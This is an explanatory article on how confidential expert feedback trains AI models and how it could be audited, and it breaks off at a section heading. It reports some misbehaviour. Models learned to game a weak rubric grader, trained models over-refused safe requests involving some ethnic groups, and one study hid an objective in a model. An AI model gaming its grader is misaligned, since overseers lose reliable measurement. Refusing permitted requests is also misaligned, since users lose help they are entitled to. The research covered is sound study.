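# Auditing confidential expert feedback in AI training

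## How expert judgments train a model, and what an auditor would check

Expert feedback is the judgments that qualified professionals make about an AI model's answers, which a developer uses to train or grade the model. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train a model to predict text, then adjust it using people's judgments about which answers are good. Almost anyone can judge answers to everyday questions, but developers pay doctors, lawyers and security specialists to judge answers about drug doses, merger contracts or software vulnerabilities. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, reports advertised rates of $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney and $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics.

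Developers and their suppliers mostly keep secret who the experts are, what they judge and which instructions they follow. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes the collection of such data as among the most opaque parts of model training. He reports that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. When a company says that physicians checked its model's medical answers, the public cannot verify the claim.

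People disagree about who, if anyone, should be able to check the expert feedback used in training. Some would leave checking to the company. Others would publish the feedback, let appointed auditors read it in confidence, have a computer certify that the agreed program processed it, or test the finished model instead. How much each approach could achieve depends on what there is to check, so it helps to trace how an expert's judgment is used to train the model.

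### From the expert to the model

In an invented example, a developer wants its model to answer questions about heart drug doses. It collects 100 answers from the model and hires nine cardiologists through a data vendor, a company that recruits experts and sells their judgments to AI developers. Each cardiologist works under a pseudonym and marks each of the 100 answers as safe or unsafe, which gives 900 judgments.

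The work starts when the developer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, which Lambert describes as covering corner cases and priorities. For the cardiologists, the instructions would have to settle whether "safe" means safe for a typical adult or also for a patient with failing kidneys. Changing that one line could reverse dozens of marks, and someone who saw only the marks would not know it had changed. Instructions do change mid-project. In December 2024 Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relayed a TechCrunch report on GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose contractors rate answers from Google's Gemini models. The old guidance let raters skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidance, they had to rate the parts of such prompts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google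 replied that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms". It gave much the same answer when, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a rater told the Guardian she had been pressured to work faster on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google may well be right, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without access to its records.

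The vendor then recruits contributors. Futurism, summarising an investigation by the magazine Inc., reported that for 11 months in 2023 and 2024 contributors flooded a programme at Scale AI, a large data vendor, with gibberish, false information and machine-written text. A former contributor said that many of them lacked the advanced degrees the work often required. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* documents a black market in accounts for AI-training work, so even after a careful credential check, the person using an account may not be the one who was vetted.

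The experts then mark single answers, as the cardiologists do, choose the better of two, or write criteria for others to apply. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom said that colleagues had lost their jobs for letting an AI model do the judging. Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, admitted to picking answers at random or deliberately choosing the worst. Mercor, the vendor that employed two of the contractors, told Cox that it prohibits such use of AI and removes anyone it catches. These accounts come from anonymous workers in very large pools, so they don't show how often a practising cardiologist does the same. To detect such behaviour, a second tier of contractors looks for repetitive wording, odd punctuation and suspicious speed. The 900 marks are each just "safe"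 or "unsafe", so of these signs an auditor could check only the timing, and only if the vendor had kept it.

The developer then selects and combines the judgments. In a typical contract, on Lambert's account, the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early ones for poor quality. Some projects also record preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduce them to a two-way choice. Among the cardiologists, a simple majority rule would give the same label to a vote of nine to nothing and a vote of five to four. Discarding judgments before the vote is counted can also reverse the result. Suppose that five of the nine mark an answer unsafe and four mark it safe. If the developer drops two of the five as unreliable, the vote becomes four to three for safe, and the training file contains the label "safe" with no sign that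 anyone disagreed. An auditor would need the discarded marks and the reason for discarding them to tell whether the two cardiologists really were careless.

The judgments must then be turned into scores, because training needs a number for every answer, including the many that no expert will read. One way is to train a reward model, a second model that learns from the human judgments to score new answers. Another is to have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a medical test set, and experts in law and finance wrote those for *PRBench* (2025). But rubrics in expert fields don't always come from experts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used a language model to write rubrics of 7 to 20 items from reference answers, because human-written rubrics were scarce in medicine and science. A rubric's origin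 matters, as a benchmark cited in *ConRub-Med* (2026) found a persistent gap between rubrics written by experts and those written by models.

The arithmetic is simple. If every weight is positive, an answer's score is

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where w is the weight of a criterion and g is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 if it does not. Say the cardiologists write a rubric that gives 5 points for the correct dose, 2 for adjusting it to kidney function, 2 for warning about other drugs and 1 for advising the patient to see a doctor. An answer with the wrong dose and everything else in place scores 5/10, exactly as much as an answer that gives the right dose and nothing more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums: an answer can miss a critical criterion and win the points back on easier ones. Now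 suppose that an earlier draft gave only 2 points for the dose, and that someone loads the draft by mistake. The answer with the wrong dose scores 5/7, or 0.71, and the correct one 2/7, or 0.29. Training would favour the wrong dose while the version that the cardiologists approved sat untouched in the archive.

A rubric is readable, which makes it easier to check. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a method that first collects a fixed amount of expert grading, distils it into a rubric, and uses the rubric in training only if it ranks answers in the order the experts preferred. Someone can then trace a low score to a particular criterion and inspect and correct it. The rubric may fit a wider range of questions less well than the sample the experts saw, so experts grade again from time to time.

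The grader can still misapply a good rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weaker grader and once with a stronger one. Every 25 training steps, they identified the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and had three leading models from different companies mark the same answers again. With the weaker grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to credit an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. The three reference models can also be wrong, and they agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Even so, their disagreement with the weaker grader was large,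 and using the stronger grader did not eliminate it. After training with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who worked without it preferred the model as it was before training, and factual correctness had declined.

In the last step, the scores change the model. In one common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. *MetaRubric* (2026) examined graders that gave credit for information an answer did not contain, and found that correcting one such mistake can move the answer to the other side of the average and so reverse training's effect on it.

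Experts' judgments reach the model only as the oversight signal, which is their feedback after selection, aggregation and conversion into scores. Even a complete archive of what the experts wrote would therefore not be enough for an audit. An auditor also needs records of the selection, aggregation and scoring, including the version of the rubric and the name of the grader.

### Four secrets

"Confidential feedback" can refer to four things: who the expert is, what the expert said, the material judged, and the developer's instructions. A developer can disclose one and withhold another. OpenAI published the labelling instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but withheld its labellers' comparisons. *PRBench* published thousands of expert criteria for other researchers to use.

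An auditor who wants to know whether nine cardiologists did the work needs proof that nine different, qualified cardiologists did it, but for most purposes doesn't need their names. One arrangement is an identity file, a separate record that links each pseudonym to a name and credentials, so that the people who read the judgments do not automatically learn who made them. The file is itself sensitive, and vendors do get hacked, as Mercor was. The material the experts judge can be even more sensitive. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The users in those conversations have the most to lose from publication, and they never agreed to take part in an audit.

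Lambert notes that default contract terms often forbid the buyer from releasing the data. A developer that wanted to release it might first have to renegotiate with its vendor.

### Audit, reproduce, contest

Calls for "checking" expert feedback conflate three activities that require different records. Auditing the feedback means checking whether the developer gathered and used it as claimed. Reproducing it means finding out whether other qualified experts, given the same task, reach the same judgments. Contesting it means challenging a judgment or its use and receiving a reasoned decision.

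| | Audit | Reproduce | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the expert is | Credentials, with access to the identity file | The qualifications required, without names | Qualifications, and any conflict of interest |
| What the expert said | All 900 marks, including any the developer dropped | The split of votes on each answer | The disputed mark and the reasons for it |
| The material judged | Proof that all nine saw the same 100 answers | Full text of the questions and answers | The answer in dispute |
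| The instructions | Every version, with dates | The exact wording the experts saw | The rule behind the mark |
| What happened afterwards | Aggregation, rubric version, grader, training run | Nothing | What the mark was used for, and who can change it |

Success in one is little evidence of success in the others. If the developer used the nine cardiologists' marks exactly as promised, the audit would find no problem even if all nine had relied on an outdated guideline. A second panel of nine might agree with the first on 95 of the 100 answers even if the developer had never used the marks in training. Neither result would much help a kidney specialist who thinks that answer 37 would harm patients on dialysis. That specialist needs to know why the cardiologists called the answer safe, and needs someone with the power to change the label. The 900 marks don't include reasons, so a developer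 that wants its feedback to be open to challenge has to collect reasons while the experts are working.

Some of the auditing might be done without anyone reading the material, for instance in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents its operator is not supposed to be able to read. But reproducing the experts' judgments requires human readers, because a new panel has to see the questions and answers.

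### What the experts are there to do

An auditor also needs a standard for assessing the experts' judgments. With nine cardiologists, an auditor could check whether they agree with each other, with the developer, or with the medical literature. Which check matters depends on why the developer asked them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgments train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

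In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for the designers and judge as the designers would if they had the time. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences", and when choosing labellers, they counted it against candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. For this role, the auditor checks whether annotators agree with the designers, and needs the designers' own answers to a sample of cases. The designers can overrule an annotator without this indicating a fault in the process.

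When annotators serve as evidence, they know or can detect something that the designers cannot settle alone. Coyne gives the example of whether a medication dose is correct, because there is a fact of the matter and the designers have no better access to it than the annotators. The auditor then checks the experts' competence and accuracy by looking at their credentials, their marks on cases with a known answer, and their agreement with one another. There is a mathematical reason to put some trust in a majority. If each of the nine cardiologists is right about a given answer with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 0.98. That result depends heavily on independence. Cardiologists who work from the same faulty instructions will be wrong together, and their agreement will look like accuracy. Agreement also loses its value as a test when the question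 is, for example, what a community finds offensive, because the aim is then to measure the spread of opinion, and the annotators should be representative of that community.

When annotators serve as an authority, their judgments bind the developer because of whom they represent, somewhat as a legislature's do. Coyne thinks this is plausible only if the annotators are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to follow their judgments. To check that the panel is representative and legitimate, the auditor examines how the developer chose its members, whether it removed any for their views, and whether it ever set their decisions aside. A panel of nine cardiologists could not claim this authority, because it represents at most other cardiologists.

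The example therefore belongs mostly under evidence, but "safe" also involves values. It covers the factual question of whether a dose exceeds the recommended maximum, but also whether having fewer strokes justifies a small risk of serious bleeding. That second question is partly about values, on which a cardiologist's view carries no more weight than a patient's. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to its role. The cardiologists would then answer two questions instead of one, and the auditor would test the two sets of marks in different ways.

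A developer may tell the public that its experts play one role while its procedure gives them another. Suppose a company announces that nine cardiologists vouched for its model's doses, but it screens them with InstructGPT's threshold. A cardiologist who differs from the company's staff on 26 of the 100 answers would be screened out, even though the disagreement may be the most useful evidence in the file. Coyne calls such a mismatch misattribution, and warns that responsibility for harm may then appear to pass to the experts while the designers keep control. An auditor who asked only whether the company had followed its written procedure would find that it had, so the auditor must also compare that procedure with what the company told the public about the experts' role.

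## Why the feedback is kept confidential in medicine, finance and security

To compare what a company did with what it told the public, an auditor has to read records that the company, its vendor and often the experts themselves want to keep private. Keeping them private can protect other people, such as patients and bank clients, as well as the experts or the company's commercial position. An auditor's promise of confidentiality largely removes the worry that a rubric will reach a competitor. It does much less for a patient who didn't want strangers, including the auditor, to read about her illness.

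### Medicine

Doctors can best judge medical answers when the questions resemble real cases, with an age, a list of drugs and perhaps a rare diagnosis. These details can identify a patient even without a name. In the United States, privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act limit what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may disclose about patients. The rules generally don't cover what people type into a chatbot themselves, so they depend on the company's promises.

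In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over such promises. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled users about privacy and that outside companies review millions of conversations without the users' consent. Their allegations resemble what Cox's sources described on Project Lily. The plaintiffs object to reviewers whom they say OpenAI let in. Closing the records to auditors would not remove those reviewers, though a defender of secrecy could say that an auditor would be one more stranger reading the conversations.

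Doctors also have reason to fear liability. Suppose one of the nine cardiologists marks an answer safe, and a patient who follows similar advice has a stroke. The patient's lawyers would want the rating and the rater's name. A malpractice claim in the United States normally requires a doctor-patient relationship, which a paid rater doesn't have with a chatbot's users, so the risk may be smaller than doctors fear. Still, an hourly fee gives them little reason to take it.

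The argument that confidentiality makes experts more candid has a precedent in hospitals. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, US clinicians can report errors to specialised safety organisations, and courts generally cannot use those reports. Congress reasoned that clinicians would report mistakes more openly if the reports couldn't be used against them. A psychiatrist reviewing AI answers might likewise hesitate to call one dangerous if the company paying her could see who had said so. Promised anonymity can also fail, as it did in 2025 when reviewers' names leaked at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. However, the hospital precedent supports less secrecy than AI companies practise, because it protects the clinicians' report on an error but leaves the patient's original medical record available to a court. The same rule would protect the cardiologists' comments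 and names, but not the dose in the answer or the split of the vote.

OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about one medical panel in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes work by more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who have practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal responses to mental-health prompts, and others analysed the model's responses, rated their safety or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from a new version of GPT-5 and from earlier models. They found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, 42% fewer where users seemed emotionally reliant on the model, and 52% fewer in conversations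 about self-harm and suicide.

The announcement does not include the clinicians' names, their individual ratings, or the full guides that define a desired response. OpenAI published HealthBench, but it also worked with the network to build evaluations for internal use. The company does name some experts. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists the council's advisers and their posts, including a professor at Northwestern University and a research director at Boston Children's Hospital. These advisers discuss general questions, such as how to notify parents of a teenager in distress, so a user would have little reason to blame one of them for a particular answer.

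The missing ratings matter for interpreting the results. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, and calls this "fair" reliability. Two people can agree by chance, however, and Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for that:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. If the clinicians called half the responses undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and OpenAI's range would give a kappa between 0.42 and 0.54, which is respectable for a hard clinical question. If they called only one response in five undesirable, chance would produce 68% agreement (0.8² + 0.2²). Kappa would then lie between 0.09 and 0.28, and at the lower end the clinicians would agree barely more often than people marking at random. An auditor would need only a count of the marks to tell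 these cases apart, without any clinician's name or any user's conversation.

An auditor would also want to know how the clinicians' ratings relate to OpenAI's reported 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fall short of its desired behaviour. OpenAI estimated that reduction under its own guides, relative to the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians' ratings showed smaller reductions, but they covered deliberately difficult conversations and used GPT-4o as the baseline, which may explain the difference. An auditor could check this by running OpenAI's automated grader on the responses that the clinicians rated and counting how often it agreed with them.

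### Finance

A banker who trains a model may still owe confidentiality to former employers and clients, who had no say in the project. El Chmouri (2025), in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload*, reported that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers writing prompts and building financial models for $150 an hour in a project code-named Mercury. They included people from JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. The Decoder's *Bloomberg: OpenAI trains AI to take on junior banking tasks* adds that outside vendors recruited the participants, some of them business students at Harvard and MIT, and that each participant built a model every week. These details come from Bloomberg, which saw documents about the project. An auditor could learn from them that the bankers had worked at well-known firms, but little about how good the bankers' models were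 or how OpenAI used those models.

A banker's skill is hard to separate from an employer's secrets. Someone who spent six years valuing pipeline companies at one bank will probably value them that bank's way, perhaps with its template and its assumptions about costs. In TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, the reporter thought some of Mercor's job postings came close to asking for a company's data as well as an employee's knowledge. One posting sought a startup's technology chief or co-founder who "can authorize access to a substantial, production codebase". Mercor said a few people had accepted such offers, but it would not describe their contracts. Unlike most employees, a founder may well have the right to sell such access.

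Some financial information is subject to stricter rules. A banker who knows of an unannounced merger could break securities law by passing its figures to someone who then trades on them. US bank regulators treat their examination reports and ratings as their own property, and a bank's current and former staff generally need permission to disclose them. A former compliance officer could explain the published lending rules to a model, but not which of the bank's loan files an examiner criticised last year. A developer that received such material would need the regulator's permission to show it to an auditor, even under a confidentiality agreement.

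These are good reasons to keep the material from outsiders, but they are also reasons the developer should never have received it. If a banker has put a client's merger into a training question, secrecy prevents the client from finding out. An auditor could find it only by reading the question, and would then know about the merger too. The developer can avoid much of this problem by having its experts work on invented companies. The bankers can still show how they would value a business, and the developer has much less to hide when someone asks to see the work.

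### Security

In biology and computer security, an expert's correction may itself be dangerous. If a virologist explains what is wrong with a faulty procedure for growing a pathogen, the explanation gives a malicious reader the missing step. Even marks without reasons can reveal the answer. If a model generates ten versions of a step and the virologist marks nine as unworkable, anyone who obtains the file knows which version to try.

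In 2025, Götting and colleagues described the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about things that go wrong in laboratory work, written with the help of dozens of virologists. They published their method and results but kept the questions private. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Any errors in the answer key would make these scores hard to interpret, but only people whom the test's makers trust with the questions could check it.

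In software security, an expert's judgment that a piece of attack code works is often much less dangerous to publish once most users have installed a patch for the flaw. An AI developer could therefore promise to release such judgments after a fixed period. That promise would make no sense in virology, where no one can issue a patch.

Classified work adds a legal barrier, since experts may not enter classified facts into an ordinary commercial system. One way around this is to give the company a sanitised version. In 2025 Anthropic described a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, which it had built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it from a list of warning signs that the agency was allowed to share. An auditor without a security clearance could check whether Anthropic had used the list as received,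 but only someone with access to the classified material could check whether the list reflected what the agency's specialists know.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Developers in every field also keep feedback confidential to protect their training methods from rivals. Their instructions and rubrics contain what they have learned about making training work, often through failed attempts that a rival could then avoid. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) argues that a competitor can reproduce a dataset more easily than the method behind it. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so publishing a rubric would permanently end that protection.

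A developer could keep the rubric from the public and still show it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Developers already rely on such agreements when they give instructions to vendors, whose contractors then read them. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor pays around 30,000 people to train models, and describes their work as secret and protected by "hefty non-disclosure agreements". A vendor may also serve several rivals at once. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor, which supplies American developers, plans to seek Chinese ones as clients. A company that accepts these risks to collect feedback has a weak case for arguing that showing the rubric to one auditor is too risky.

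Developers can also argue that people will game a rubric once they know it. A careless contractor could write whatever satisfies the checks, and a rival could train its model on a test's criteria until a high score meant little. With safety rubrics, people who want forbidden help could also learn to phrase requests so that they pass. These concerns are plausible, and they matter most while a rubric is still in use. But secrecy alone does not prevent gaming. The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained learned to exploit a weak grader simply because training rewarded them for it. An outsider who could read the rubric and the grader's marks might have noticed this sooner than the developer did.

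### What the experts know about the client

The secrecy often extends to the experts themselves. The Verge's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers* follows Katya, an unemployed worker whom Mercor hired after an interview with an AI system called Melvin. She had to install monitoring software. She and hundreds of others wrote prompts, ideal responses and criteria for evaluating answers. She enjoyed the work but did not know which company she was working for or what the project was ultimately for.

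A vendor can defend not telling experts who the client is. Cardiologists who don't know whose model they are judging can't favour it or mark it down out of dislike for the company, and they can't tell a competitor what the company is working on. But they also can't check for conflicts of interest. A lawyer whose firm is suing an AI developer should not help train that developer's model, and she can only refuse if she knows who the client is. Experts who don't know what their judgments are for also can't say whether those judgments are suitable. A cardiologist might accept a rough answer in a test of general knowledge but reject it as training material for a model that will advise patients. The vendor could at least tell experts how their judgments will be used, and could check them for conflicts of interest without naming the client.

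### The Mercor breach

In spring 2026 hackers broke into Mercor and, by their own account, took several terabytes of its data. They got in through LiteLLM, a free software library that programmers use to connect applications to AI services. According to The Next Web, a group called TeamPCP first compromised a security scanner named Trivy, then used it to steal a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials and published two poisoned versions of the library. These stayed online for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the machines that ran them. The Next Web dates the poisoned versions to March 27, but TechInformed reports that LiteLLM dates them to March 24.

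Mercor was the first victim to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had reached it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). It called itself one of thousands of affected companies. Smalley's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* quotes its statement that its security team had "moved promptly to contain and remediate the incident". Outside specialists were helping it investigate. The extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had Mercor's data and began to auction it. Nolan (2026) asked Mercor about the gang's claims for *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* and received no specific answer.

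The public account of what the hackers took therefore comes mostly from the hackers and from people suing Mercor. They describe about four terabytes of data: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of recorded video interviews and identity documents. The Next Web reports that the material may include names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers. One lawsuit, according to The Jerusalem Post, also lists facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. A screenshot taken during a task could show the question, the instructions and the expert's answer. If it is filed under the expert's account, a pseudonym elsewhere in the records does little to protect the expert's identity.

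The evidence that the developers' methods leaked is weaker. According to The Next Web, Wired reported that the breach may have exposed how several AI companies select data, instruct data labelers and plan their training. Nolan described reports about customers' datasets and secret projects as unconfirmed. The samples Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal Slack messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. This material might reveal anything from almost nothing to a good deal about a client's project.

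Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely because of this possibility. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects going. Anthropic made no public comment at the time, and The Next Web understood that Google was assessing the damage. In July, Dina (2026) wrote in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business because of the breach, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google remained customers.

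Contractors began to sue almost at once. On April 1, Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed a proposed class action in federal court in California, alleging that Mercor had left more than 40,000 people open to identity theft. HR Dive found at least four such cases in the same court that month. The plaintiffs accuse Mercor of negligence, breach of an implied contract and violations of privacy, among other things, and want it to cover the cost of protecting themselves from fraud. Hausfeld, the law firm that published *Mercor Data Breach*, filed another suit on April 21. The Wall Street Journal later counted at least seven suits, according to The Jerusalem Post. Some plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' devices and shared their background checks with partners. Mercor denies wrongdoing.

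Mercor has still attracted investors since the breach. In November, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation before the breach (Foody, 2026). He says more than five million experts now belong to the company's network, but does not mention the breach.

Defenders of secrecy can fairly cite the Mercor hack. If an auditor had kept a complete copy of Mercor's records, the hackers would have had a second target. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of the records has a 5% chance of a leak in a given year. With two independent holders, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. On this reasoning, an auditor should read the records where they are stored and take nothing away.

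But the breach is also a reason not to leave the only full record with the vendor. Mercor's contractors worked under strict secrecy, and the hackers still got in. Someone who steals access keys may be able to change or delete files as well as copy them. If the cardiologists' 900 marks existed only on the vendor's machines, nobody could later prove that they hadn't been changed. The record might also become hard to reach when a client leaves, as Meta did, or when contractors sue and the vendor has its own interests to defend.

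There are alternatives to keeping a second complete copy. The developer could keep the marks under pseudonyms while another organisation kept the identity file, so that a thief would have to steal from both to learn which cardiologist gave which marks. If each has a 5% chance of leaking in a given year and the leaks are independent, the chance of both leaking that year is 0.25%. An outside body could also store a cryptographic fingerprint of the marks, a short code that doesn't reveal the file's contents but would no longer match the file if anyone altered it. Nobody needs to keep hours of interview video indefinitely once a trusted checker has confirmed the expert's identity and credentials, although deleting the video makes a mistaken check harder to discover.

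The 0.25% figure assumes that the two organisations fail independently, and the attack on Mercor gives reason to doubt this. The Next Web cites an estimate that LiteLLM is in 36% of cloud environments. Two record-keepers that both ran the poisoned version of LiteLLM could have lost their keys within the same 40 minutes.

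## Publishing the feedback so that others can reproduce it

A developer could avoid choosing record-keepers by publishing its feedback, without the experts' names, for anyone to download. The main argument for this is that people the developer did not choose could then find errors. They may think to count something that nobody else has, whereas an appointed auditor usually works from a brief and looks for problems that somebody has already thought of. Some scientific journals publish reviewers' reports partly for this reason. When Anthropic asked four teams to find an objective it had hidden in a model, the only team that failed had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data.

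### What outsiders found in Anthropic's data

The best test of this argument so far uses feedback from crowdworkers rather than experts. In 2022 Anthropic published its Helpful and Harmless dataset, a large collection of human choices between pairs of model answers. Other researchers have cited the work more than 1,000 times and trained more than 200 models on the data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues at two research institutes in Montreal audited the dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2025) and presented the results at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

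Anthropic had collected the data in two parts. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful of two answers, which made the other the preferred answer. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get more varied conversations, and workers' questions ranged from violent crimes to what the model would write in alphabet soup.

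The auditors read 400 conversations to work out categories. They then drew 4,200 more at random, a tenth of the harmless part, and labelled the preferred answer in each. They found 11.8% of these answers acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing a string of punctuation. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowdworker had picked them because the alternative was worse.

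The crowdworkers had followed their instructions. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer in such data is often just the better of two, and a model can still learn from the comparison. But a developer who downloads a file labelled "harmless" may expect mostly good refusals and would find few. The percentages call for some caution because the auditors labelled the conversations themselves, with only one auditor per conversation. Anyone can check the labels against the same public data.

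Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models on different versions of the data. They chose GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B because these had not had extensive safety training. After training on the helpful part alone, the models refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe requests in XSTest, a test for over-cautious behaviour. After training on the full dataset, they refused between 44% and 62%. Their refusal rate for safe requests also rose, from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%.

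These mistaken refusals affected some groups more than others. The auditors inserted each of 50 identity terms into 50 test prompts about discrimination. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the safe prompts that contained "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The models had apparently learned from the dataset to associate some groups with danger. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in its harmless part, and "old" and "young" more often in its helpful part.

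To test this explanation, the auditors removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of the identity terms and retrained the models. GPT-2's refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23% and OPT's from 26% to 21%, but Pythia's rose slightly, from 16% to 17%. All three models also refused fewer unsafe requests, so some of the improvement may just reflect weaker safety training. These models are tiny by current standards, and the percentages would not carry over to a modern chatbot, but the same kind of flaw could occur in expert feedback. If most of the answers that the nine cardiologists marked unsafe were about elderly women, a model might learn to refuse elderly women's questions. An auditor who only checked whether the developer had followed its procedure would not notice this flaw.

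The auditors also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset. Half of them describe a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as necessary for safety. The auditors suspect that some of this trade-off comes from poor data and oversimplified goals.

### How little data comes with its methods

Few datasets allow this kind of work. Lambert knows of no open model released with all its data and methods. He names two datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent releases of human preferences. One reason is cost, since he considers a contract of about $500,000 small, and few companies will give away data that expensive. But he also reports that training works best with judgments on answers from the model being trained or a closely related one. A rival would therefore gain less from comparisons of last year's answers, which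 strengthens the case for publishing them after a delay.

The collection methods matter because small changes in the task change the labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 720 items from Anthropic's dataset to 33 computer science students. Each student compared pairs of answers and, at a different time, rated the same answers one by one. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a possible choice. If one panel of cardiologists saw answers singly and a second panel saw them in pairs, the two panels might disagree for that reason alone.

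### What OpenAI released with HealthBench

Among the large AI developers, OpenAI has come closest to a full release of expert judgments with HealthBench, although it is a test set rather than training data. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI published 5,000 conversations, the 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, and the code. Justin Norden, who runs the company Qualified Health and teaches at Stanford, welcomed the release because it let others verify the results.

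OpenAI also published 60,896 individual judgments in which physicians said whether an answer met a criterion. These came from 186 of the 262 physicians. The file identifies them only by code and doesn't give their specialties. It records each judgment only as "met" or "not met", so readers can't see the reasons behind it. Outsiders also can't use the release to check the expert feedback that OpenAI uses in training.

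The patients in HealthBench are invented. HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care* quotes Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health team, on "the privacy constraints of using realistic data". Invented conversations protect patients but may miss what real patients ask. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) built a finance test from 230 real questions, selected from tens of thousands of requests to AI systems. They had people remove personal details but otherwise kept the wording, and published the questions with the models' answers and the grading rubrics. Publishing medical cases this way would be harder because they can identify a patient even without a name.

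HealthBench is public, so others can rerun it. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version in an open collection of model tests, gave GPT-4o a score of 0.32, the same as in OpenAI's paper. But on a sample of 250 hard questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with the 0.02 OpenAI had reported. The standard error was about 0.02, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the difference. The rerun used a cheaper model as grader, which may explain it. A rerun also takes the physicians' criteria as given, and finding out whether other physicians would have written the same ones requires asking them. HealthBench now has a successor for clinicians' own questions, HealthBench Professional, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as 525 cases with physician-written rubrics.

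### How often experts agree

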